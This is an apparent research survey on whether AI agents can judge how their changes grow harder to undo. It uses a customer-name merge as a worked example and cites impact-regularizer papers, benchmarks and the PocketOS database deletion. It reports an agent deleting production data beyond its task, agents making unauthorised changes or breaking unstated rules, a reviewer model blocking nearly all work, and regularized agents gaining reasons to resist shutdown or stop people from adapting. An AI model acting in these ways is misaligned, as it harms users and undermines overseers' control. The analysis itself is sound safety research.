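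Including the outside programs in the state makes offsetting less attractive, because restoring the columns no longer returns the world to the baseline. But it also gives the agent a reason to stop people from adapting, since each firm that switches to full_name makes the old arrangement harder to reach. An agent with a starting-state baseline, or with a future-task reward and no baseline, could protect its score by delaying partner firms' access to the API or holding back the new documentation, just as the agent in the sushi problem could by keeping the hungry person from eating.

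Krakovna and colleagues proved that a future-task reward with an inaction baseline creates no incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events. The proof shows that doing nothing is at least as good as any other course for an agent that is at its starting point and has no other reward. It doesn't cover an agent that has already merged the columns. In that agent's baseline world, nobody has adopted full_name, so keeping firms from adopting it would bring the real world closer to the baseline.

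Designers could try to prevent offsetting by rewarding the agent for every day that the task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that an agent rewarded this way has a reason to avoid being switched off. Here it would also have a reason to oppose a reversal that the company wanted.

### Charging for entrenchment in advance

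The stepwise baseline removes both incentives by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. On day 30 the baseline already includes the merged table, so the agent gains nothing by splitting the names or delaying partner firms. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, a 2025 paper, still uses this baseline and penalises only losses.

However, the baseline on day 30 also contains all the entrenchment that has built up, so the agent has to pay for that entrenchment at the time of the merge. It can do this with *inaction rollouts*, which are forecasts of what would happen if the agent did nothing further. The agent makes one forecast that begins with the merge and one that begins without it, and compares what it could reach in each. Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole forecast, giving later steps less weight:

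rollout value of x = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ × reach(state after k steps, x).

Suppose x is the old arrangement with all current customers, each forecast step is a day with γ = 0.99, and reachability is multiplied by 0.999 for each hour of work. Without the merge, the rollout value is 1. With the merge, if reversing it after k days takes 1 + 7.6k hours, the value is about 0.57. The agent therefore loses 0.43 of its ability to return to the old arrangement. An agent that looked only at the first evening would have estimated a loss of 0.001.

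This calculation does detect entrenchment, but almost all of the 0.43 comes from the forecast, in which the agent does nothing while customers keep joining and firms keep rewriting their programs. If the agent's model of the world left out those customers and firms, the loss would fall back to 0.001. In the gridworld experiments, the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Turner and colleagues' simpler method compares the two forecasts at a single later date, so the loss also depends on the date chosen and would be 0.009 on day 1 and 0.50 on day 90.

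It also isn't always clear what doing nothing means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the measure doesn't penalise it for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if the company's agent also sends out the nightly export file, its inaction would stop the file. The partner firms' programs would then fail in the baseline forecast too, so the measure would penalise the agent little or not at all for breaking them with a new layout.

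Lindner and colleagues add that an agent in a rollout can't finish what it has started. A robot considering a jump has to assume that it won't prepare to land. This could discourage a staged migration, in which the agent adds full_name beside the old columns and fills it later, because the forecast would show the company permanently stuck with an empty column. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent follow its actual plan in the forecast.

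Even with a good forecast, the agent has no reason to prevent harm it has already been penalized for. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise measure penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent leaves the door open. The company's agent would be in the same position the day after the merge. It could still slow the growth of the reversal cost by having the sign-up form collect given and family names separately, but the measure wouldn't reward it for doing so.

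The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, which rewards closing the door but reintroduces offsetting. Lindner and colleagues want an agent to reverse what it did only as a means to its task, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of completing the task. They suggest that a diagram of causes and effects could separate the two, but in 2021 they still considered offsetting an unsolved problem. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans over a fixed period and compares the result with inaction over that period, so it may undo recent changes but not old ones. For the merge, a period of a few hours might work well, because the nightly export would not have gone out yet. But the right length depends on how soon other people start to rely on a change, which the agent can't tell from the elapsed time.

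### A bucket of water

All these measures also depend on which differences between states count. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot that can save time by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill it. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of work. If the water is from a late husband's last bath, the loss is irreversible.

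The physical event is the same each time, so Armstrong concludes that any measure of irreversibility needs some information about what people value. The robot can't avoid the bucket to be safe, because almost every action destroys something that somebody could care about, and an agent that avoided all such actions would do almost nothing.

The merged names are like the water. A rule that splits the names restores everything the company needs if it only prints labels, but if it writes letters, a person has to decide how to split 7,500 names. A customer whose given name is Anna Maria may not consider her record restored if the rule has moved Maria into her family name.

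Turner replied in the comments that attainable utility preservation doesn't aim at literal reversibility. The robot would walk around the bucket, because kicking it changes how well the robot could pursue most goals. Turner sees the measure's purpose as keeping an agent from catastrophically taking power away from people, and for that the molecules don't matter. This is a reasonable defence of the measure as a guard against catastrophe, but the measure is less useful to a company deciding whether to merge two columns, since a harmless merge and a harmful one could change the agent's abilities equally.

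Krakovna thought the discussion of molecules missed the core of Armstrong's objection, which is that a measure with no information about human values can't distinguish a valuable bucket from a worthless one. She suggested two ways to supply that information. Designers can lower β if the robot has to put out a fire beyond the pool, or they can give more weight to the states or goals that people care about. An agent might infer some of those weights from how people have arranged the world. Armstrong agreed, since he had claimed only that such measures need some information about human preferences.

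Another commenter, michaelcohen, suggested that attainable utility might reflect how hard something is to restore without any such information. For any goal that needs the salt mixture, kicking the bucket lowers the attainable value by roughly what it takes to make the mixture again, so an expensive mixture would get more protection than a cheap one. Applying this to the merge would require goals whose rewards fall with every hour of work, so that the penalty rises with the hours needed to reverse it. michaelcohen was unsure whether the measure behaves this way. It would also leave out hours that other people spend unless the goals included them.

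### Counting what other people can do

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, include other people directly. When the agent finishes its task in state s, it receives an extra reward based on how well others can expect to do from there:

total reward = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s).

Each V is a possible account of how good a state is for somebody else, and P(V) is its probability. The full formula also discounts the second term. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects. Another version replaces V(s) with the lower of V(s) and V's value at the starting state, so the agent loses reward for harming others but gains none for helping them.

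They tested the formula in a simulated kitchen that a second agent uses after the first finishes. They compared an agent using the formula with one that ignored the future and one that imagined doing the next task itself, as in the future-task approach. Each cell shows the extra steps for the first agent and then for the second.

| Situation | Ignores the future | Imagines doing the next task itself | Considers the second agent |
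|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients spoil if the fridge stays open | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The second agent is allergic to peanuts | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| The second agent is too short for the top shelf | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The second agent needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the shelf example, the agent that considered only itself put the salt on the top shelf, which it could reach easily and the shorter agent could not. A saved copy of the name columns can create the same problem. The company's agent can restore the columns from it in an hour, but the delivery firm can't access the copy and would still have to rewrite its program.

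On day 30, the company's agent could use this formula to decide whether to reverse the merge. Suppose the old columns are worth 30 working days to the company. Reversing the merge would require two days of work on each of 32 outside programs and save two days on each of the other eight, a net loss of 48 days for other people. With both coefficients at 1, the total is 30 − 48 = −18, so the agent should keep the merge. With α₂ = 0.5, the total is 30 − 24 = +6, so the agent should reverse the merge.

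A high coefficient can also cause problems. In another experiment, the shortest path ran through a garden whose owner hated trespassers. With α₂ = 1, the first agent walked around the garden. With α₂ = 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. An agent that cared that much about the clerk in accounts might stop everyone from changing the export layout.

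The model's main limitation for estimating entrenchment is that others act only after the first agent has finished, and always by fixed rules. The agent can count the work the delivery firm does to adapt to the merge, but the model has no later round in which the company changes its mind and the firm has to adapt again. In most of the experiments, the agent also knew exactly what the others wanted. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that if the forecast of other people's values is wrong, the extra reward could encourage harmful behaviour.

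In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out that a bystander can lose influence without any state becoming unreachable. An assistant can cause this by taking over a decision. The researchers measure influence as *empowerment*, or how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. They trained assistants to help one user in generated gridworlds, and the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the gridworlds, depending on the conditions.

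Empowerment could miss the name merge, though. Krakovna and colleagues observe in both of their papers that empowerment might stay the same if an agent destroyed one option and provided another. An API that replaces family_name with full_name might leave its clients with as many options as before, even though their programs no longer work.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) bases its measure of power on people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Under the related approach in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the agent doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals, but it does need a model of how people behave given their goals. For the merge, this model amounts to much the same forecast of customers and partner firms that the rollouts require.

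### Tests outside gridworlds

Researchers have recently begun to apply similar ideas to language-model agents. Kang and colleagues' POLAR system searches for a way back before each tool call, which is close to a reachability measure for customer-service software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the value functions of attainable utility preservation with arbitrary evaluators and tunes the penalty's weight online. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies agents that share a code repository and do each other favours without the required review. On tasks designed as traps, 43.7% of completed favours harmed an absent team.

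*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects by checking every change an agent made against a list of what the user had authorised. Eleven language models each attempted 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and 15.2% of the runs included an unauthorised change. The rate was about twice as high when the target was part of a series or had related records in another tool. But this method doesn't estimate how serious a change is, and it wouldn't flag the name merge if somebody had asked for it.

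None of these tests measures how much harder a change becomes to undo as time passes. An experimenter could test this by giving simulated firms a month to rewrite their programs around full_name, then asking the agent to restore the old columns and adding up the work this takes for everyone involved.

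## How well do present agents judge what can be undone?

Agents now change real databases, and even the strongest still misjudge which changes are safe. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) reports a benchmark in which models work on two-machine clusters of Postgres, a widely used database program, while other programs keep using the same databases. PostgresAI sells tools for Postgres and uses the results to promote its own design, so it has an interest in showing that models working alone are dangerous.

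Models working alone broke live clusters 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated rule against restarting the database. Three of these attempts broke the live primary server, which accepts new data. The other two stopped in rehearsal only because a threshold the model had set for itself was exceeded. Checking whether the action could be undone would not have helped much here, because a restart leaves the stored data unchanged. The harm is the interruption to everyone using the database.

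Grok 4.7 made a different mistake when it dropped indexes that looked unused. Postgres counts index use separately on each machine, and the count on the primary was zero. But a replica, a second copy of the database that answers read-only requests, relied on those indexes, and losing them crippled it.

PostgresAI also tried models as reviewers of other models' changes. GLM 5.3 saw a change finish quickly on a small table and approved it, although the same change could lock a large table and leave other programs waiting. Claude Haiku 5.5 took noisy readings from the test copy as signs of danger and blocked almost everything. A small copy can mislead in other ways too, since deleting a 128-row table takes milliseconds but deleting a 5.1-tebibyte one can stall the standby machine. Rehearsing the name merge on the first evening would be misleading in a similar way, because the copy would contain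 none of the customers who join later.

In PostgresAI's proposed design, one model suggests a change, a fixed program rehearses it on a copy of the cluster, and a second model reviews the evidence. The company replayed the models' changes through this process, which blocked 12 of the 13 harmful ones and approved 377 of the other 378. Those 378 include changes that PostgresAI had not classified as safe or harmful. PostgresAI acknowledges that it tested the design on cases it had already seen. Even if the 13 harmful cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share blocked would run from about 64% to nearly 100%, and several of them probably came from repeats of one task. The process would presumably approve a name merge that ran smoothly, since the merge would do no visible damage to the cluster.

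### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using an access token with broad permissions.

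According to a more technical report in the AI Incident Database, one command did so much damage because Railway's interface required no confirmation and did not check which environment the command applied to. Railway also kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the agent deleted them along with the data. The newest remaining copy was three months old. The whole sequence took nine seconds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

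Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* described months of data as wiped out, and Railway had at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups. But within days, Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and now applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly.

PocketOS still had more than 30 hours of disruption. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and emphasized the agent's written admission. That admission is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not it is true. The token's permissions and the missing confirmation step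 explain more.

A check for an undo command would have classed the database deletion as irreversible, because the agent had no such command. That warning would have been right, even though Railway turned out to be able to recover the data. For the name merge, the same check finds an undo script and gives no warning.

Deletions are also more likely to be reported than slow lock-in. PocketOS could identify a single command, the time it ran and the customers it stranded. If the agent had instead merged two columns that people missed six months later, nobody could have named the day going back became impractical, and there might have been no incident to report. The remedies are likewise suited to deletions. A 48-hour delay before deletion is sensible, but 48 hours is too short to reveal many merge errors, half of which came to light only after a month or more in the earlier estimate.

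### Teaching models to ask first

Developers have also focused on sudden, obvious losses when training or instructing models. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which every tool is labeled by its effect. A "write" changes something the agent can correct later, such as a meeting time. A "destructive" action deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, and the agent must propose it and wait for the user's approval. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it.

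Before training, the small open model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent things without approval 94 times in the main test. Training on examples from the simulated office raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. But asking for approval first carried over only partly to new tools, because the model had learned to associate it with the names of the tools it knew. Adding the effect labels to the descriptions of unfamiliar tools helped only a little.

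Larger models probably generalise better, but even a model that obeyed the labels perfectly would miss that some actions become harder to undo over time, because the labels stay the same. Kovalenko and Redchych label a change of delivery address as a "write", which is correct only until the van leaves. The name merge with a saved copy would also be a "write", no matter how many firms had rewritten their programs.

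The makers of the leading models give comparable guidance in general terms. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for special caution about potentially destructive actions and suggests that the best time to stop for a person's confirmation is usually just before such an action. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late-2025 version, directs models to minimise harmful side effects, tell users about side effects, and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. An agent could follow both sets of guidance and still merge the columns without asking anyone, because it would have an undo script ready.

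Anthropic's constitution warns against giving AI systems forms of real-world power that could become effectively irrevocable. An agent could apply the same reasoning to something as small as an export file, but it would have to make that connection itself.

### Agents that build on their own code

Some recent coding benchmarks come closer to measuring entrenchment because they make an agent work with the results of its earlier choices. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives a new requirement and has to extend its existing program without seeing the tests.

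One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files, and its first stage doesn't require the agent to prepare for other languages. The second stage adds two languages, and the fifth adds three more. An agent that wrote rules for Python throughout its program has to rewrite much of it twice, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate can add to them.

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested completed any problem from start to finish. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of stages, counting tests carried over from earlier stages. It passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages, which means many of its failures came from older features that no longer worked.

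Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far a program's complexity had collected in a few large functions. They give each function a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function. *Erosion* is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, and four functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 5. Their masses are 200 and 4 × 25 = 100, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%. Splitting the large function into four more small ones would bring erosion down to zero.

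Average erosion was 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 public projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects. Telling agents to avoid bad habits made their early code cleaner but did not generally slow the decline. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per stage in the agents' programs as per sampled commit in the public projects. That comparison is less convincing, because a stage adds a whole feature, while a commit may change only a few lines.

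The cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from the start of a problem to the end. The increase could reflect entrenchment, or the later requirements may be harder. No stage requires the agent to withdraw an earlier feature or return to an earlier design.

These scores are weak evidence about the newest models. In October 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* still ranked GPT 5.5 first, at 14.3%, and listed no results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or any version of Fable. Those models appear on a related benchmark on the same site, LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design code libraries that other agents can use. Opus 5.5 led with a pass rate of 48.9%, followed by Fable 5.1 with 47.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 45.1%. Designing for other users is closer to the problem of the API, but a pass rate does not measure how hard a library would be to change once others had adopted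 it.

### Bad foundations or unrepaired faults?

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in work on existing software. They reconstructed 98 pieces of development work from the histories of seven public projects and had agents carry them out in sequence. Models that scored over 80% on isolated tasks reached at most 38% when they had to build on their own results. Agents kept adding new features at a steady rate but increasingly failed to keep old ones working. The 38% came from Claude Opus 4.6, so this result is also several model generations old.

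A falling score could mean that the agent's earlier code was hard to build on or that the later work was more difficult. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these causes by giving an agent the same task twice, starting once from code the project's developers had written and once from code the agent had written in earlier tasks. They tested five agent systems and two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects.

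Agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second task and 7.2 at the third. If a success also required every test from the earlier tasks to pass, the overall gap was 14.0 points. Almost all of it came from cases in which the agent's code was already failing some of those tests:

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
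|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row comes from the scoring, since an agent that inherits a failing test has to fix it to succeed, even though nobody asked it to. But agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 points less often in those cases. In one project, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting text into lines. It reused that logic in the next task and failed again, but it completed the same task when it started from the developers' version.

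When the agent's own code passed the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point for later work as the developers' code. Neither the amount of code the agent had changed nor the number of other parts that depended on that code made a measurable difference. Later work was harder mostly because of unrepaired faults rather than poor design.

This is some evidence against the idea that agents' design choices quickly trap them. It doesn't show whether the same is true of longer projects, because Pan and colleagues used only three tasks in a row, and the developers' own solutions typically changed 17 lines. Agents in *SlopCodeBench* built programs from scratch over up to eight stages. In both benchmarks, the agents worked alone, and no customers or other firms built on what they made.

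### How agents spread an early choice

Agents can also speed up entrenchment by copying what they find. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked four coding agents to add a feature to a small program where two solutions would work equally well, such as naming a field project_id or projectId. With no relevant examples in the program, all four agents preferred the same solution. When the existing code consistently used the other one, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials.

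Agents in this experiment were told to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the near-perfect rate partly reflects obedience. Which code they followed is more informative. When the three most closely related files used one solution and three files in a neighbouring part of the program used the other, the agents adopted the related files' solution in 96% of trials and the neighbouring files' solution in 4%.

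After the merge, agents that add features to the customer part of the company's API will therefore probably write them to use full_name. Each new feature adds another dependent to the merged column, though nobody at the company has decided to commit to it. The earlier estimate of 7.6 hours a day left out these internal programs, and a company whose agents write a lot of code could accumulate them quickly.

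The habit can also make a change harder to undo. If the company restored the old columns but left full_name in nearby files, agents might keep using it. Zhu and colleagues found that a written rule was the most reliable correction. In a test with two agents, a rule stating that the new choice took precedence over existing code worked in 59 of 60 trials. An example of the new code without such a rule worked in 38, and the agents never switched when given neither. In four public projects, adding a rule to the standing instructions that agents load at the start raised the number of successful trials from 0 to 117 out of 120.

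### Records that go out of date

An agent that works for a company over months also needs to remember what it changed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. The surveyed research focuses more on storing and retrieving this information than on correcting it or recovering from its effects, and the survey calls rollback "the rarest capability". This finding applies only to the selected works, which the survey describes as a map of a chosen area and not a full census.

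Their definition of what an agent should keep track of includes its outside commitments, such as a partly completed purchase. Someone should be able to trace each commitment to the record that authorised it and find out whether decisions that followed from a bad record can be reversed. POLAR and the reversibility classes from Waghmare and Sufi address part of this problem, but both apply to one action at a time.

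Ding and colleagues also warn that an old summary can override fresh evidence if the agent retrieves the summary more readily. In the customer database example, the agent noted on the first evening that the merge "can be undone in an hour". That was accurate then, but an agent that trusts the note on day 90 will underestimate the work by a factor of nearly 700, even if its memory works perfectly. A safer note would include the date of the estimate and what must be recounted, such as the customers who have joined since and the programs that read full_name.

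### The missing measurement

Existing tests cover separate parts of the problem. In the table, "later work" means that somebody builds on the change before the test ends.

| Test | Later work | Someone tries to go back | Scores a forecast of the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SlopCodeBench* | By the same agent | No | No |
| Pan and colleagues | By the same agent | No | No |
| Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments | One edit by someone else | Yes | No |
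| *REVERSAL-BENCH* | None | Yes | Yes, for a simulated robot |

None of them combines all three. As a result, no one has measured how closely an agent's forecast of R(t), made before a change, matches the effort needed to reverse the change after other people have adapted to it. PGAIBench's reported results don't fill this gap either, because they count damage to a running cluster, not the growing effort needed to reverse a change that works.

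The test with simulated firms described earlier could fill the gap if the agent first recorded its forecasts for several dates. On each date the experimenter would measure R(t) by reversing the change in a copy of the simulation. If F(t) is the forecast, a simple measure of error is

error factor = the larger of F(t)/R(t) and R(t)/F(t).

Reversing the merge on day 30 takes 229 hours, so an agent's forecast of 1 hour would be off by a factor of 229, and a forecast of 150 hours by a factor of about 1.5. The test would also need to include changes that stay easy to reverse, because otherwise an agent could do well by always forecasting a long reversal.

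A large forecast error doesn't always lead to the wrong decision, as the $25,000 threshold for the export layout showed. So the experimenter could also record how often the forecast led to the right decision.

The simulated firms would be the weakest part of such a test. The experimenter would have to assume how quickly they adapt to a new layout, and that assumption could determine much of the result. In the estimate for the merge, the assumed rate of adaptation accounts for 45% of the daily growth in R(t).

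## How can an agent keep the way back open, and at what price?

An agent whose forecasts may be far off can also keep the change easy to reverse. It could merge the name columns using a slower method that programmers call *expand and contract*, rather than all in one evening. The database first expands to hold names in both the old and new forms, and contracts to the new form only when everything works with it.

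### The merge in six steps

Like the earlier estimate, this one assumes that 250 ambiguous names arrive each day and take a minute each. If the company takes one of the steps below and changes its mind after 30 days, going back involves the following work.

| Last step taken | Work to go back 30 days later |
|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty full_name column | Drop the column, which takes minutes |
| 2. Write new and edited names in both forms | Stop writing full_name and drop it, which takes minutes |
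| 3. Fill in full_name for the existing million customers | The same |
| 4. Move the programs that read names to full_name | Switch the company's own programs back, perhaps a day's work |
| 5. Stop writing the old columns | The same day's work, plus 125 hours of settling names |
| 6. Drop the old columns | All of that, plus an hour to restore the saved copy |

Writing names in both formats is useful only if the sign-up form still has separate fields for given and family names. If the form switches to a single box early, the program has to guess how to fill the old columns, and the change is no longer easy to reverse after step 2.

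Moving the readers is easier to reverse than it looks. A program can always join a given name and a family name, although it can't reliably split a full one. The company can therefore return to the old columns and keep sending full_name to the delivery firm, which doesn't have to change its program again.

The company loses its easy way back when it stops writing the old columns. The columns still hold a million names, but from that day on, 5,000 customers a day join without anyone asking for their family names. An agent that watches for destructive commands would raise the alarm only at step 6, when 150,000 of these customers may already have joined.

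Some tools add a safeguard at that last step. Vitess, a system for running large databases, renames a dropped table instead of deleting it at once, and users can reverse the operation for a while (Vitess, *Managed, Online Schema Changes*). A similar delay before deleting the old name columns would protect the original million names but would not supply the missing ones.

### The same steps in Google's F1 database

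*Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) describes a database that changes its schema in small steps like these. F1 stored the data for Google's advertising business. Hundreds of servers shared the data and could not all switch to a new schema at once, so during a change some used the old schema and some the new one.

Under these conditions, an abrupt change can corrupt the data. Suppose the new schema adds an index. A server with the new schema inserts a customer and an index entry. A server with the old schema then deletes the customer but leaves the entry, because it has no record of the index. To prevent this, F1 takes each new index or required column through two intermediate states:

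absent → delete-only → write-only → public

In the delete-only state, servers remove values but add none. In the write-only state, they keep values up to date, but users can't read them yet. F1 fills in any missing values before making the column public. To drop a required column, F1 goes through the states in reverse order and deletes the data before removing the column.

Rae and colleagues showed that if a step is safe in one direction, it is also safe in the other. "Safe" means that servers on neighbouring versions don't corrupt each other's data, which doesn't guarantee a full return. While a column being removed is write-only, it stays complete, so F1 could make it public again without repairs. Once it is delete-only, new rows have no value in it. F1 could rebuild missing index entries from the table, but not family names that nobody had recorded. Moving from write-only to delete-only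 is F1's equivalent of stopping the old writes.

This caution slows changes down. A typical F1 change took 10 to 20 minutes even when no data needed rewriting, because no server may fall more than one version behind. During schema changes, the median write time rose from 107 to 179 milliseconds, though the median query took only 3.5% longer. The procedure is also hard to get right. Rae and colleagues found two subtle bugs in the live system while developing their formal model.

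An F1 server shuts down if it can't confirm that it has the current schema. But the company can't shut down the delivery firm's program, so it may have to support both forms for months.

### How long to keep both forms

Every program that edits names has to update both versions. If a program updates only one, the two disagree and somebody has to find out which is right. The old sign-up form is also still awkward for people with only one name, who are among those the merge should help.

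Suppose this extra work takes 20 minutes a day, and the company postpones the end of the old writes by D days. If T is the day on which someone finds an error, the expected work is

P(error) × (250/60) × E[max(T − D, 0)] + D/3 hours.

The first part is the time spent settling names that arrived after the old writes stopped. The second is the upkeep of both forms, which the company pays for whether or not there is an error. With the earlier chances of discovery on days 1, 30 and 90, the totals in hours are:

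| Chance of an error that people would reverse | Stop old writes at once | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.9 | 11.3 | 30.0 |
| 25% | 28.6 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 57.3 | 35.0 | 30.0 |

Keeping both forms for 30 days is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above about 15%, and keeping them for 90 days is worthwhile only if it is above 40%. The company should commit promptly to a routine change that the agent has rehearsed well.

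Half-finished changes also burden people who had no part in them. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025) report in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* that old test files tend to multiply because developers copy them when writing new ones. Google's code also accumulates switches for experiments that ended long ago, and somebody has to remove each switch and the code behind it. A company that keeps two forms of every name just in case may find after a few years that nobody knows which one to use.

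### Slowing the growth of dependents

The company can give outside programs a similar period of overlap with a *versioned interface*. Version 1 of the API returns `given_name` and `family_name`, version 2 returns `full_name`, and each client's developers switch when they are ready. Like deprecation, this makes dependents adapt more slowly. But the company must support two interfaces, and because version 1 needs real family names, it will start returning blanks or guesses soon after the old writes stop.

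Supporting two versions can also require code to convert between them. When Google replaced an old Java library for dates and times, it could not update thousands of uses at once. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues describe how engineers sometimes had to add conversion functions where updated and old components met. These functions let engineers migrate the code in pieces, but they had to be maintained until the migration was finished.

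*Staged exposure* means showing a change to a few users first. If only 5% of new customers saw the single name box, about 12 ambiguous names would arrive each day instead of 250. After 30 days, settling the accumulated names would take a little over six hours instead of 125. The company would finish switching to the new form later and have to run both forms in the meantime.

The stages have to last long enough for errors to appear. According to *The Rollback Is the Product*, by the software commentator paddo (2026), Amazon starts a release on one machine and takes most of a week to reach the rest. Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses four six-hour stages. Both schedules would finish well before the monthly letters, when 30% of the errors in the earlier estimate came to light. paddo similarly argues that six hours is too short to test a change to an AI product if the complaints arrive three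 weeks later.

Staged exposure works better for faults that a program can detect quickly. Google Cloud reports that when Google moved its software to Arm, a different family of processors, a monitoring system automatically withdrew programs that kept crashing or ran very slowly there, so that engineers could fix them later. This kind of monitoring would not detect that a company had begun addressing customers by the wrong name.

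Announcing an end date can slow entrenchment or speed it up. If the company documents full_name as on trial until 1 March, a cautious firm may wait before rewriting its program. An end date for the old fields hurries firms into adapting, but it also limits how long the company pays to support both old and new fields. Without a date, the work may never get done. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bloomberg funds migrations with hard deadlines and tracks them to completion, while useful but less urgent ones wait behind new features. For the merge, it would be sensible to end the old fields after the first quarterly accounts.

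A *planned outage* can reveal dependents that don't appear in any log. Google's programs use a service called Chubby to agree on matters such as which of several servers is in charge. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) reports that several installations each served tens of thousands of clients at a time. According to Google's *Service Level Objectives*, the worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. Google's engineers therefore took Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised. Teams then discovered unsafe dependencies soon after adding them, much as GREASE exposes faulty servers early.

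The company could withhold family_name for one day before it stops the old writes. Any program that needed the field that day would fail, and the company could restore the field within minutes. But the test interrupts real work, and it would miss most weekly and annual jobs. The agent should therefore arrange for people to run those jobs on the day of the outage.

### When the agent should ask a person

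A question takes up somebody's time, so it should be worth more than that time. A rough measure of its value is

P(error) × P(the person catches it) × expected reversal cost.

For the merge in one evening, with a 2.5% chance of an error and a reviewer who catches half of them, asking saves an expected 0.025 × 0.5 × 210, or about 2.6 hours. For a change that always takes one hour to reverse, it saves 45 seconds. If the reviewer needs 15 minutes to answer, the agent should ask about the merge but not the other change. At these rates, asking saves time overall only when the expected time to reverse a change is more than 20 hours.

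The share of errors the reviewer catches depends on how many questions the agent asks. If it asked about 100 changes a day, the reviewer would need 25 hours to answer. If the reviewer began approving requests without reading them and caught only 5% of errors, even the question about the merge would be worth barely 16 minutes.

Reviewers already face this pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review rose just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) cites telemetry showing that reviews took up to 91% longer with AI-assisted work.

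*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that human review of AI-written code gives no real assurance, and that agents can do the job better and at lower cost. That may be right about finding defects, since a second agent could well notice that the splitting rule mishandles Icelandic names. But whether the company should stop recording family names depends on what it wants, and reading the code more carefully won't settle that.

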